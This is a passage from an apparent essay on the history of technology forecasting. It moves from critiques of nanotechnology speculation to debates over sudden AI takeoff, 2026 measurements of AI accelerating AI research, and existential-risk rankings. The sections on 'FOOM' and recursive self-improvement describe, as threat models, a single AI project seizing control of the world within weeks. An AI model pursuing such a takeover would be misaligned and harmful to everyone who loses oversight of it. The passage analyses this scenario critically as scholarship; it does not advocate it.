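Softer machines have done better. In 2013, chemists in Manchester reported a synthetic molecule that moves along a track and joins three amino acids in order, although it takes many hours to do what a ribosome does in a fraction of a second. Biologists now use AI to design working proteins that never existed in nature, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on protein design. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who was enthusiastic about *Engines of Creation* around 1990, wrote in July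 2026 that molecular technology keeps improving but has "very much not developed along Drexlerian lines". He noted that even researchers inspired by Drexler ended up with wetter and messier methods. He still admires the book as a model of serious speculation.

### "If and then"

Alfred Nordmann, the philosopher who had been rapporteur of the European expert group on converging technologies, thought that speculation of this kind did harm even when it was serious. In *If and Then*, published in the journal *NanoEthics* in 2007, he examined claims such as that if nanobots could one day repair every cell, then society must decide now who will be allowed to live for centuries. The first half of such a claim mentions something that might conceivably happen, and the second half presents it as a fact that demands a response. Anyone who asks whether nanobots will work then seems to be avoiding the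 moral issue.

It is a logical mistake to conclude that B is urgent from "if A, then B is urgent" and "A is possible". Those premises imply only that B may become urgent. Nordmann's practical complaint was that ethical attention is scarce, so a committee that spends hours on immortality has less time for workers who breathe in nanoparticles.

In an essay reprinted alongside his reply to Freitas and Merkle, Jones drew on Nordmann to explain why ethical debates had made wild forecasts more respectable. When philosophers discuss the social consequences of a machine, readers assume that engineers expect to build it. Jones thought organizations such as the Foresight Institute benefited from this, because they presented themselves as studying the consequences of advanced nanotechnology while promoting Drexler's version of it. He also blamed mainstream science. The US National Cancer Institute had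 introduced its nanotechnology plan with a "challenge goal" of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015, a year in which about 600,000 Americans died of the disease.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in the same journal in 2008. She argued that ethicists should work on whatever protects or creates the most value, whether or not the issue is speculative. In her view, if attention is scarce, it should go where it will do the most good, which may or may not be to existing problems. She also argued that a rule against speculation would leave scientists without guidance at the stage when they can most easily change course, and would exclude some of the most important work in ethics.

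Roache responds directly to the argument about scarcity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a billion people has the same expected loss as the certain death of a million, which nobody would call a distraction. But in 2008, any such probability for Drexler's replicators would have been a guess. If the true figure was one in a billion, the expected loss was a single life, and workers breathing in nanoparticles deserved more attention. Roache's rule therefore makes Nordmann's question about plausibility more important, because where attention should go depends on the answer.

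### A grandmother's lifetime

In *Singular Simplicity*, his contribution to the IEEE Spectrum report, Nordmann (2008) attacked the claim that progress is speeding up. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, airplanes, nuclear power, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen the information age, the birth-control pill, and a moon landing that led to little. His one statistic was that child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent during his grandmother's life.

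The comparison is uneven, because she lived for about eighty years and he was 52. The statistic also works against him. The figures below are approximate infant deaths per 1,000 births in Germany, where he taught (West Germany for 1956 and 1965).

| Period | At the start | At the end | Percentage fall | Fewer deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1965 | 230 | 24 | 90 | 206 |
| 1956–2008 | 39 | 3.5 | 91 | 35.5 |

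In percentage terms, doctors and public health workers achieved as much in his 52 years as in her 80, so progress was faster in his lifetime. Measured by the number of children who survived, however, her era achieved about six times as much. Kurzweil's charts use percentages, while Nordmann's argument depends on how much people's lives changed, so each could take these figures as support.

Another of Nordmann's claims, that illness and death from cancer and stroke continued "practically unabated", was partly wrong when he made it. In the United States, the age-adjusted death rate from cancer was only about a tenth lower in 2008 than in the 1950s, but the rate for stroke had fallen by roughly three-quarters. Readers also posted long lists of advances he had left out, including organ scans, satellite navigation, mobile phones and cheap air travel. One reader raised a better objection, arguing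 that past acceleration is only supporting evidence for a singularity and that what matters is whether anyone can build a machine that improves itself. The example of Nordmann's grandmother counts against Kurzweil's single curve, but has little to do with I. J. Good's intelligence explosion.

Nordmann's criticism of extrapolation is stronger. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute from their brains to a computer, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts concluded that by 2020 such communication would be as fast as speech. A twentyfold gain every four years would have reached the speed of speech before 2014, and about 200 times that speed by 2020. Nordmann objected that the enthusiasts ignored the real limit, the intense concentration that users needed for every letter. He thought that removing the need for it would require knowing far more about how particular thoughts correspond to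 events in the brain.

The forecast failed, and Nordmann had correctly identified a bottleneck that the curve left out, but researchers got around it sooner than he had predicted. In 2023 two American teams each used implanted electrodes to turn a paralyzed person's attempts to speak into text, at 62 and 78 words a minute, nearly half the speed of conversation. They recorded the brain's commands to the muscles of speech and trained software to recognize them, which didn't require a theory of thoughts.

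### What a forecast does to choice

In *Googling the Future*, David Sanford Horner, a British writer on computer ethics, objected to the certainty of Kurzweil's predictions more than to their dates. Kurzweil writes that things "will" happen, not that they "may". Horner compared Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns to the laws of history that Karl Marx and Herbert Spencer claimed to have found. He argued that if history follows a law, people can only wait for it, and that such forecasting "radically devalues human choice". Langdon Winner had given Congress a similar warning in 2003.

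Nordmann (2008), in *No Future for Nanotechnology?*, saw the announcement that everything will change as a threat, since it implies that people should prepare themselves. Governments then pay philosophers to study how society should respond, and the philosophers end up exploring what people may choose within a future that supposedly nobody can refuse. He quoted the German researcher Armin Grunwald on why it is odd to want perfect knowledge of a fixed future: "if an optimal prognosis were possible, it would have no use."

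Horner went further and called all technological forecasting "essentially fraudulent", arguing that its logic was flawed in a way better data could not fix. That is too strong. Chip companies forecast the next generation of chips well enough to spend billions on factories, and governments plan schools from the number of babies already born. If Horner were right, he also could not say that Kurzweil's future is unlikely. His argument is strongest against forecasts of inventions nobody has made yet, because anyone who could fully describe a future discovery would already have made it.

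Believing a forecast does not have to make people passive. Joy accepted much of Kurzweil's timetable and responded by demanding that researchers stop. Kurzweil called the technologies inevitable and then asked Congress for more money for defenses, so he evidently thought people could still influence some of the future. Horner's charge is fair when the decision being called inevitable is the one under discussion, such as whether to build machines that could replace people.

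### Dupuy: when nobody can add up the risks

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thought most writing on the ethics of nanotechnology wasn't ethics. Borrowing an example from Immanuel Kant, he described two honest shopkeepers, one who thinks honesty is right and one who fears losing customers. They behave identically, but only the first acts morally. Dupuy argued that a report listing the hazards of nanotechnology and how to manage them offers only prudent advice, of the kind the second shopkeeper follows.

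He also thought the method could not meet its own requirements. Calculating a risk requires an outcome that people agree is harmful, its probability, and an agreed scale for measuring the harm. None of these exists for the "transformation of civilization" promised in the 2002 American report. The scale is the hardest to establish, because the technology may change the values people use to judge it. Someone who tried in 1900 to weigh the harms and benefits of the contraceptive pill would have relied on ideas about women and families that the pill later helped to change.

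This is a serious objection to cost-benefit studies of brain implants or much longer lives. It applies less to studies of the dangers that worried Joy, such as an engineered plague. Everyone agrees that such a plague would be harmful, and no plausible change in values would alter that. For ordinary nanoparticles, toxicologists can supply all three inputs the calculation needs.

Dupuy thought ethicists should examine dreams of conquering death or redesigning nature, even if the science behind them is bad, because such dreams shape research long before anything works. Nordmann describes Dupuy's proposed method, "enlightened doomsaying", in which people focus on a single future that is catastrophic enough to repel them and credible enough to make them act, and then prevent it. The fear of accidental nuclear war may have led to arms control in this way.

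This method is hard to reconcile with his objection to calculating risks. Even if nobody can say whether the transformation would be good or bad, or how likely it is, somebody still has to decide which catastrophe is credible enough to fear. Dupuy derived his catastrophe from the plan to build self-organizing systems, which can change abruptly and without warning, as a lake does when pollution tips it into a new state. Nordmann remarked that it was not yet clear whether engineers could harness such processes at all, which is again a question about plausibility.

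### Acting before the evidence is complete

The best reply to all these critics is that some dangers leave no time to respond once they are certain. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, though nobody had yet seen the damage. The United States banned most such spray cans in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, and the gases already released stay in the air for decades. A policy of dealing only with present problems would have delayed action and allowed more ozone to be destroyed.

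But that "if" was much better supported than Drexler's. Factories were already making the gases, and chemists could test each step of the reaction in the laboratory. Nordmann could accept this case and still criticize debates about immortality.

Nordmann's position is harder to defend on artificial intelligence. *Singular Simplicity* treats superintelligent machines and nanobots in the bloodstream as parts of one fantasy, and in 2008 there was little evidence to separate them. Eighteen years later the nanobots are about as far away as Jones expected, while AI systems write most of the code at the companies that make them. A committee that followed Nordmann's advice would have been right to ignore nanobots but badly prepared for AI. Kurzweil's critics made the mistake of rejecting both ideas together, which he had encouraged by presenting them as a single package.

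Biologists have since speculated about a future risk in a more disciplined way. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science against making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Nobody can make them yet, and the group thought it would take at least another decade. Mirror bacteria might spread simply because immune systems and predators could not recognize them. They would not need to be better designed than natural bacteria, so Jones's reason for dismissing gray goo would not apply to them. Some of the signatories had been working toward such cells. The group explained how the bacteria might survive, published a technical report of about 300 pages for others to criticize, and asked colleagues to stop work toward making them before anyone had one to test.

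## 2000 to 2026: human evolution as evidence about sudden jumps in AI

After 2000, economists and AI researchers took up Vernor Vinge's comparison with the rise of humans, but on a narrower question. They debated whether AI would improve in steps small enough for people to react to, or whether an unimportant system might become overwhelmingly powerful within weeks. Both sides have used human evolution as evidence.

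### Hunting, farming and industry

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Robin Hanson looked for earlier jumps in the size of the human economy. He fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output since two million BC, measuring output by the number of people it could have supported at subsistence level. Growth seemed to fall into three periods, which he called modes, each with its own steady doubling time.

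| Mode | Doubling time | Date it became dominant | Speed relative to the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times |

The date for industry looks odd because the modes overlap. Hanson combined an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* with the formula

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If *a* is large, the economy switches abruptly to the bigger mode, and if *a* is close to zero, the growth rate changes very gradually. The best-fitting value of *a* was 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labor, but only 0.094 for industry, which helped farming and received workers from it. On this model, the industrial revolution was still under way in 2000, when the world economy was doubling about every 15 years, and the growth rate should have kept rising. Instead,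 it has fallen to roughly 3 percent a year, so output now doubles about every 23 years.

If a fourth growth mode were again 144 to 246 times faster than the one before, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Even at the slower rate, it would grow almost seven-millionfold in a year. Hanson thought that anyone who took the model seriously should expect a very dramatic change within a century, unless growth reached physical limits first.

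Two ratios are very little evidence for a forecast. Even if every speed-up is a random draw from one unchanging distribution, as the forecast assumes, the third has only a one in three chance of falling between the first two. Hanson added another ratio by treating the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as an earlier mode, but that is not economic growth. The forecast also depends on the choice of formula. A sum of four exponentials fits the same data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7, and gives a next doubling time of anywhere from about 18 days to four years.

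The data are also thin. Only two population estimates cover the period before 10,000 BC. Hanson called the evidence on animals, foragers and early farmers "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. According to the abstract of another version of the 1998 paper, the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode.

The same history can also look like one long acceleration. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano lists how long world output took to double each time since the year 0. The first doubling took about 1,000 years, and the next seven took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The acceleration then stopped, and doublings took 20 years or more. The list doesn't show where farming ended and industry began. A modeler commenting on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* thought the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might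 add nothing to an ordinary argument. The research group AI Impacts, in *Historical economic growth trends*, also found it unclear how much weight such trends deserve.

### The argument from apes

Even if Hanson's modes are real, they describe a whole economy speeding up, which is not the same as one machine overtaking everybody. He debated that possibility in late 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias, which they then shared. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might rise from obscurity to control of the world in weeks or even hours, an event the two men called "FOOM". One of his main reasons came from human evolution, and he developed it in a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In outline:

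1. Human brains are a little over three times as large as chimpanzee brains and have the same general layout.
2. Natural selection produced the difference in six or seven million years, working in its usual way, and did not slow down as brains improved.
3. The difference in power is far greater. Chimpanzees fish for termites with twigs, and people have walked on the Moon.
4. Past some threshold, therefore, a modest improvement in a mind can enormously increase what it can do.
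5. AI developers could cross such a threshold with a modest improvement, perhaps without expecting to.

Yudkowsky needed the second step to answer Hanson's earlier point that engineers make the easy improvements first. He reasoned that if each gain in intelligence were much harder than the last, natural selection would have stalled somewhere between apes and people. He also thought that AI had an advantage over evolution because a machine could rewrite its own design.

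Whether a threefold increase counts as modest depends on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that nobody has a scale of AI ability with equal units, like a thermometer's, so nobody can say whether a new model is a big leap or a small one. The comparison with apes has the same problem, because it measures brains by volume and power by achievements such as Moon landings, but has no scale for ability itself that would show whether it rose smoothly or jumped.

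Hanson doubted that one project could pull so far ahead of the rest. He thought a mind owes only a little of its ability to a few deep insights about design, and most of it to many separate pieces of knowledge, which many people and firms build up and trade. He also argued from his growth modes that the leaders had shared more of the gains with each transition. Early humans' rivals left few descendants, whereas farmers mixed more with the hunters around them, and Britain's neighbors copied its factories within decades. An AI project that kept all the gains would reverse this trend. But the trend is drawn from the same three transitions as the doubling times and is no better supported.

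AI development since then has looked more like Hanson's account. The strongest systems of 2026 came from several large companies that spent vast sums and stayed within months of each other. Yudkowsky could answer that the threshold still lies ahead, and that even a one-month lead is large if a month is enough to win.

### What was evolution aiming at?

Christiano disputed the fourth step in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that chimpanzees and their ancestors did not survive mainly by doing science or inventing tools, so selection did little to improve these abilities. Small changes that would have made an ape much better at technology could therefore go unselected for millions of years. When conditions changed and such abilities became advantageous, evolution produced many easy improvements at once.

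Dog breeding works in a similar way. If breeders have selected only for herding for a century, someone who starts breeding their dogs to find explosives could make quick progress, because nobody has used up the easy gains. A kennel that has bred for scent all along should expect slower and steadier improvement. Christiano thought AI companies resembled that kennel, because they aim directly at useful abilities and collect the easy gains as they go. Before anyone builds an AI that can transform the economy, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one that is already very valuable.

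He turned this into a testable forecast. In a "slow takeoff", world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Growth during those four years would average 19 percent a year, about six times the present rate, so even his slow case would be faster than any past growth in world output.

The weak point is the claim that AI developers always aim at what matters. Early language models learned to predict text, and their ability to translate or write code was largely a by-product. In 2024 companies began putting much more effort into training models to reason step by step, and scores in mathematics and programming rose quickly. This is much like the herding breeder who changes goals. Similarly quick improvement could happen in any ability that developers have neglected because they had no good way to train it.

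### Does the credit belong to brains or to culture?

No single brain could have achieved the Moon landing, which the third step credits to the human brain. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their power mainly to knowledge that accumulates over generations. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived well there and ate cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers had the same brains as the Yandruwandha and ate nardoo too, but they did not know how to remove its toxin, and they wasted away with full stomachs.

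Experiments support the same conclusion. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to about a hundred chimpanzees and a hundred children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but far better on social tasks, especially copying a solution someone had shown them. Some of the gap in reasoning opens later in life, but these children were already ahead in the skill that lets knowledge accumulate.

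If Henrich is right, there may still have been a threshold, when people became able to copy one another well enough to gain knowledge faster than they forgot it. But the growth in knowledge that followed took tens of thousands of years and required hardly any further change in the brain.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, applied this to AI in a 2023 essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Animals learn a great deal in their lifetimes, but before culture, almost all of it was lost when they died. Culture let each generation keep what earlier ones had learned, an enormous gain that can happen only once. AI developers have never had to start from nothing, because they train their models on human writing.

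Pope's argument removes one reason to expect a sudden leap in AI but suggests another possible one. An AI agent that spends a day learning how a company's software behaves may lose most of that knowledge when the job ends, unless somebody saves it. If a thousand copies could pool everything they had learned at the end of each day, they would accumulate knowledge much faster than people, who have to teach each other in words. Nobody knows how large that gain would be, and human history has no close parallel.

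### What the fossils show

The ape argument treats the human leap as sudden. Fossils and tools make it possible to check, at least roughly.

| Years ago | Species | Brain volume (millilitres, approximate) | Typical technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 million | *Australopithecus afarensis* | 450 | Perhaps simple stone flakes |
| 1.7 million | Early *Homo erectus* | 600–900 | Flakes and the first hand axes |
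| 500,000 | *Homo heidelbergensis* | 1,200 | Better hand axes |
| 100,000 | *Homo sapiens* | 1,400 | Shell beads, pigments, varied tools |
| 10,000 | *Homo sapiens* | 1,400 | Early farms |
| Today | *Homo sapiens* | 1,350 | Computers |

Thomas Püschel and colleagues analyzed seven million years of fossils in 2024 and found that brains grew gradually, with most of the increase taking place within species rather than in jumps when new species appeared. Technology advanced less evenly. Toolmakers were still producing hand axes more than a million years after the first ones. In another 2024 study, Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps needed to make stone tools and found that complexity stayed low until about 600,000 years ago and then rose quickly.

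In 2000 Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks showed that much of the behavior archaeologists had attributed to a sudden "human revolution" about 50,000 years ago had appeared earlier in Africa, piece by piece, over more than 200,000 years. Archaeologists had based the idea of a revolution on the appearance of art and elaborate tools in Europe, which some explained by a mutation affecting the brain. The change in Europe happened mostly because people who already had these skills arrived there.

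Brain size is also a poor guide to ability. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species from Indonesia, had a brain about as large as a chimpanzee's and made stone tools until roughly 50,000 years ago. The largest increase in human power, from the first farms to the present, came with no increase in brain size.

The record therefore supports Yudkowsky's contrast between steady brains and rapidly growing power, but it weakens the link between them. It also leaves open how fast an equivalent change in AI would be, because the answer depends on whether the human change is dated from the first *Homo sapiens* or the first farmers. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, or 5 percent of the time since the split from chimpanzees. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, which is 0.2 percent of that time. AI research is about seventy years old, so the equivalent period would be three and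 a half years by the first date, which favors a gradual transition, and seven weeks by the second, which favors a sudden one.

### Jumps in other technologies

Technology offers many more cases than human evolution. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), AI Impacts reported on 37 trends, such as the length of bridges, the speed of travel and the power of explosives. The group measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. If the longest bridge span had been growing by 10 metres a year and a new bridge beat the record by 500 metres, that would be a 50-year discontinuity. The group called a jump large if it equaled at least a century of progress, and robust if the data were good and the earlier trend was clear.

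Ten events passed both tests, and another 53 were smaller or less certain. The atomic bomb was by far the biggest of the famous ones, equal to several thousand years of earlier progress in explosive power per kilogram. The George Washington Bridge, opened in 1931, almost doubled the record span. The list also included the first transatlantic telegraph cables and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that works at far higher temperatures than earlier ones.

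Large jumps happen, but they are uncommon, and the true rate is probably lower than the survey suggests because the researchers looked for trends where they suspected a jump. Some jumps came from a new physical effect, as with the bomb, and others from a decision to build something much bigger than anybody had before. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was several times the size of any earlier ship. It failed as a passenger liner and was most useful for laying one of the telegraph cables that the survey also counts as a jump.

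A discontinuity on a graph can therefore have little effect on the world. Even the atomic bomb killed about as many people at Hiroshima as conventional firebombs had killed in Tokyo five months earlier, although it soon changed war far more deeply. A technology can also transform a field without departing far from its trend line. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program, started the modern boom in AI, but AI Impacts found that it improved accuracy by less than ten years' worth of progress at the earlier rate.

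### A bet about mathematics

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued again in late 2021 and spent a long time looking for near-term predictions on which they differed, but found few. One was whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 percent or more, and Christiano put it at 8 percent.

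In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Google DeepMind's system had missed gold by a single point the year before, so the jump was fairly small. The result favors Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two. Both men had expected slower progress, and fast progress is consistent with both of their theories.

### How fast is AI improving now?

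By 2026 people could measure the speed of AI progress directly, though not very well. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR on 20 November that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

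A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase every year, but it is still ordinary exponential growth, with no jump. AI Impacts' yardstick gives strange results for a trend this fast. A ten-year discontinuity would need 33 doublings at once, taking the horizon from 27 hours to more than 200 billion, and a hundred-year discontinuity would multiply the horizon by 10^100. If a company released a model tomorrow able to do a task that takes a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, it would be only 22 months ahead of the trend. That jump would be too small to count as a discontinuity in the survey, but it could still be dangerous because it might leave governments and rival companies no time to respond.

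The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from two to thirty minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If AI improves at a constant pace, its time horizon will seem to jump as it passes through the easier range. Something similar may have happened in human evolution, if brains that were improving slowly reached a point where slightly better copying and planning let our ancestors do much more.

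The estimated doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But if the people who were timed were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

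A bigger doubt is that the tasks leave out work that is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report that METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and its researchers judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies have concentrated their training. It found no speed-up on a fourth measure, in which models work without outside tools, though there was little early data for comparison. This is roughly what we would expect from Christiano's kennels, with quick gains where developers aim for them and slower ones elsewhere.

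### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Neither apes nor early humans redesigned their own brains, so human evolution is poor evidence about I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. The best evidence comes from inside AI companies, and in the autumn of 2026 it was conflicting.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding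 Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the researchers were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration, and that they saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year.

The public has to take the attribution to AI largely on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping competitors, which is plausible.

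*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) is a personal essay by a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment. It argued that a doubling of the pace of progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers. If half of past progress came from bigger training runs and half from better methods, and training runs keep growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. If methods had supplied two-thirds of past progress, they would need to improve two and a half times as fast.

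Better methods depend in turn on both labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that these matter equally:

rate of improvement ∝ (labor)^0.5 × (experiments)^0.5

If computing power stays fixed, labor has to rise by the square of the improvement. She assumed a two- to threefold improvement, which requires four to nine times as much labor, and settled on about ten because the easy ideas are found first. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve. The estimate is sensitive to the exponent on labor. For methods to improve two and a half times as fast, labor would have to rise less than fourfold with an exponent of 0.7 but 21-fold with an exponent of 0.3.

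If faster researchers build better AI, which speeds them up further, the effect could compound. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, drew a similar conclusion about recursive self-improvement (RSI), but allowed that the estimates might be wrong or a bottleneck might appear. As in Hanson's 1998 formula, whether growth explodes depends on how quickly further improvements become harder, and one year of faster progress is too short to show how quickly that is happening.

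Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) came to a different conclusion about Google DeepMind. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI was writing most of the company's production code. Google's own capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. That human work may determine how fast research advances, like the building work in John Quiggin's example of the house.

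Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from Google and OpenAI to argue that AI does much worse on real work than on tests. Extending METR's trend to September 2026 suggested that the best models should finish 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam estimated that this task length was 133 times the one for work inside OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, which were about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. Part of the gap may arise because employees sometimes give models jobs that nobody could do, and because the trend line includes Anthropic's models, which may be ahead. But even a gap a tenth as large would be a good reason not to treat METR's hours as hours of ordinary work.

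The two companies' results need not contradict each other. Anthropic may have sped up while Google did not, and the measure covering all developers, at 1.4 times the old rate, lies between their results. Both companies also have a stake in the answer, and each controlled what the public could see.

### A steeper line or a jump?

Steady growth, accelerating growth and a jump would call for different responses, but the first two are hard to tell apart early on. For example, a time horizon of 27 hours might keep doubling every 3.6 months. If the first doubling took 3.6 months but each later one took 20 percent less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite after 18 months.

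| Months from now | Steady doubling (hours) | Doublings that keep shortening (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 27 |
| 6 | 86 | 96 |
| 12 | 270 | 820 |
| 15 | 480 | 7,100 |
| 18 | 860 | infinite |

After six months the two differ by 12 percent, far less than the uncertainty in a single measurement. By the time the difference is unmistakable, most of the 18 months have passed, so a company that waited for clear evidence of acceleration would have little time left to act.

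A jump should be easier to spot, because one model would land well above the line. The pseudonymous dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph of Anthropic's scores and suspected that it shows a jump. The points fit quite well with a substantial jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with a steeper line. The graph has too few points to settle the question. If dprkay is right, the jump came with a new and larger family of models. That makes it more like the *Great Eastern*, which somebody decided to build, than like an ape that happened to cross a threshold.

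## 2000 to 2026: risk researchers drop the word and AI companies adopt it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued with Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano about sudden jumps in AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. At first he wanted to build superhuman AI as soon as possible, because he assumed that such an intelligent mind would also be good. Within about a year he doubted this and turned to making AI "friendly". He later called everything he had written up to 2002 completely obsolete. The institute dropped the word "singularity" in 2013 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did so in 2014, but a decade later the heads of AI companies were using it freely.

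### A ranking with nanotechnology at the top

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) offered people who worried about future technology a different concept, the existential risk, where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A large asteroid and an engineered plague can both qualify, and neither requires a singularity. Bostrom began with accelerating technological progress, but he used it to explain why so many of the dangers were new.

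Bostrom then listed ways in which intelligent life might die out suddenly, roughly from most to least probable. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war and the possibility that people live in a computer simulation that gets shut down. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, engineered germs fifth and accidental gray goo sixth. He offered the order tentatively, as a starting point for discussion.

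He put nanotechnology first because he thought a destructive nanobot would be much easier to develop than a defense against it. Like Bill Joy, he expected the technology to be harder to control than nuclear weapons. He ranked accidents lower because careful engineering could prevent them, but warned that armies might not accept such precautions, just as nuclear powers had kept missiles on hair-trigger alert.

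He could cite a real experiment for engineered germs, which he ranked fifth among the dangers, but only designs for the danger he ranked first. In the experiment, Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice instead produced a mousepox that killed every unprotected mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

Later estimates placed nanotechnology lower. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants at an Oxford conference how likely various dangers were to cause human extinction by 2100. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord published estimates for the next hundred years in *The Precipice*. Ord also counted disasters that people survive but never recover from, so the last two columns are only loosely comparable.

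| Danger | Bostrom's rank, 2002 | Oxford survey, 2008 (median) | Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology used as a weapon | 1 | 5% | No separate figure |
| Nuclear war | 2 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Superintelligent AI | 4 | 5% | 10% |
| Engineered germs | 5 | 2% | 3% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 6 | 0.5% | No separate figure |

In those eighteen years, nobody had proved molecular manufacturing impossible or built a defense against it, but AI had advanced quickly while assemblers had not. Bostrom could still defend his 2002 ranking as a reasonable guess at the time, because he held that a risk depends on what people know when they have to decide. He counted the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk for this reason, since some of the bomb's builders had feared it would ignite the atmosphere, which later turned out to be physically impossible.

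### Treder's complaint

The institute reached a wider public through its Singularity Summits, which *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates to 2006 through 2012. The organizers defined the singularity as an "event horizon" beyond which present models of the future may stop giving reliable answers, once someone creates strong AI or enhances human intelligence. This is close to what Vernor Vinge meant. But the 2009 speakers included Ray Kurzweil, who forecast dates from a smooth curve, and Hanson, who had failed to get a precise concept from Vinge. Yudkowsky divided the discussion into three schools, which he called accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, and which roughly match the views of Kurzweil, Vinge and I. J. Good respectively.

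Mike Treder, who had written about molecular manufacturing with Chris Phoenix, complained that July in *Singing the Singularity* that the concept had become "over-invested with emotion, ideological leanings, and tangential agendas" (Treder, 2009). To him, people who insisted that the singularity was inevitable looked as if they had given up healthy skepticism. He thought those who called it desirable were praising something whose effects they admitted they could not foresee. Some also suggested that they alone could make it friendly, which reminded Treder of earlier elites who had thought themselves the best and brightest. He worried most that the promise of a superintelligence that would cure disease and end poverty gave people an excuse to ignore both in the meantime.

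Treder still expected "some sort of intelligence-driven discontinuity", probably before 2100, and wanted people to study it and try to influence it.

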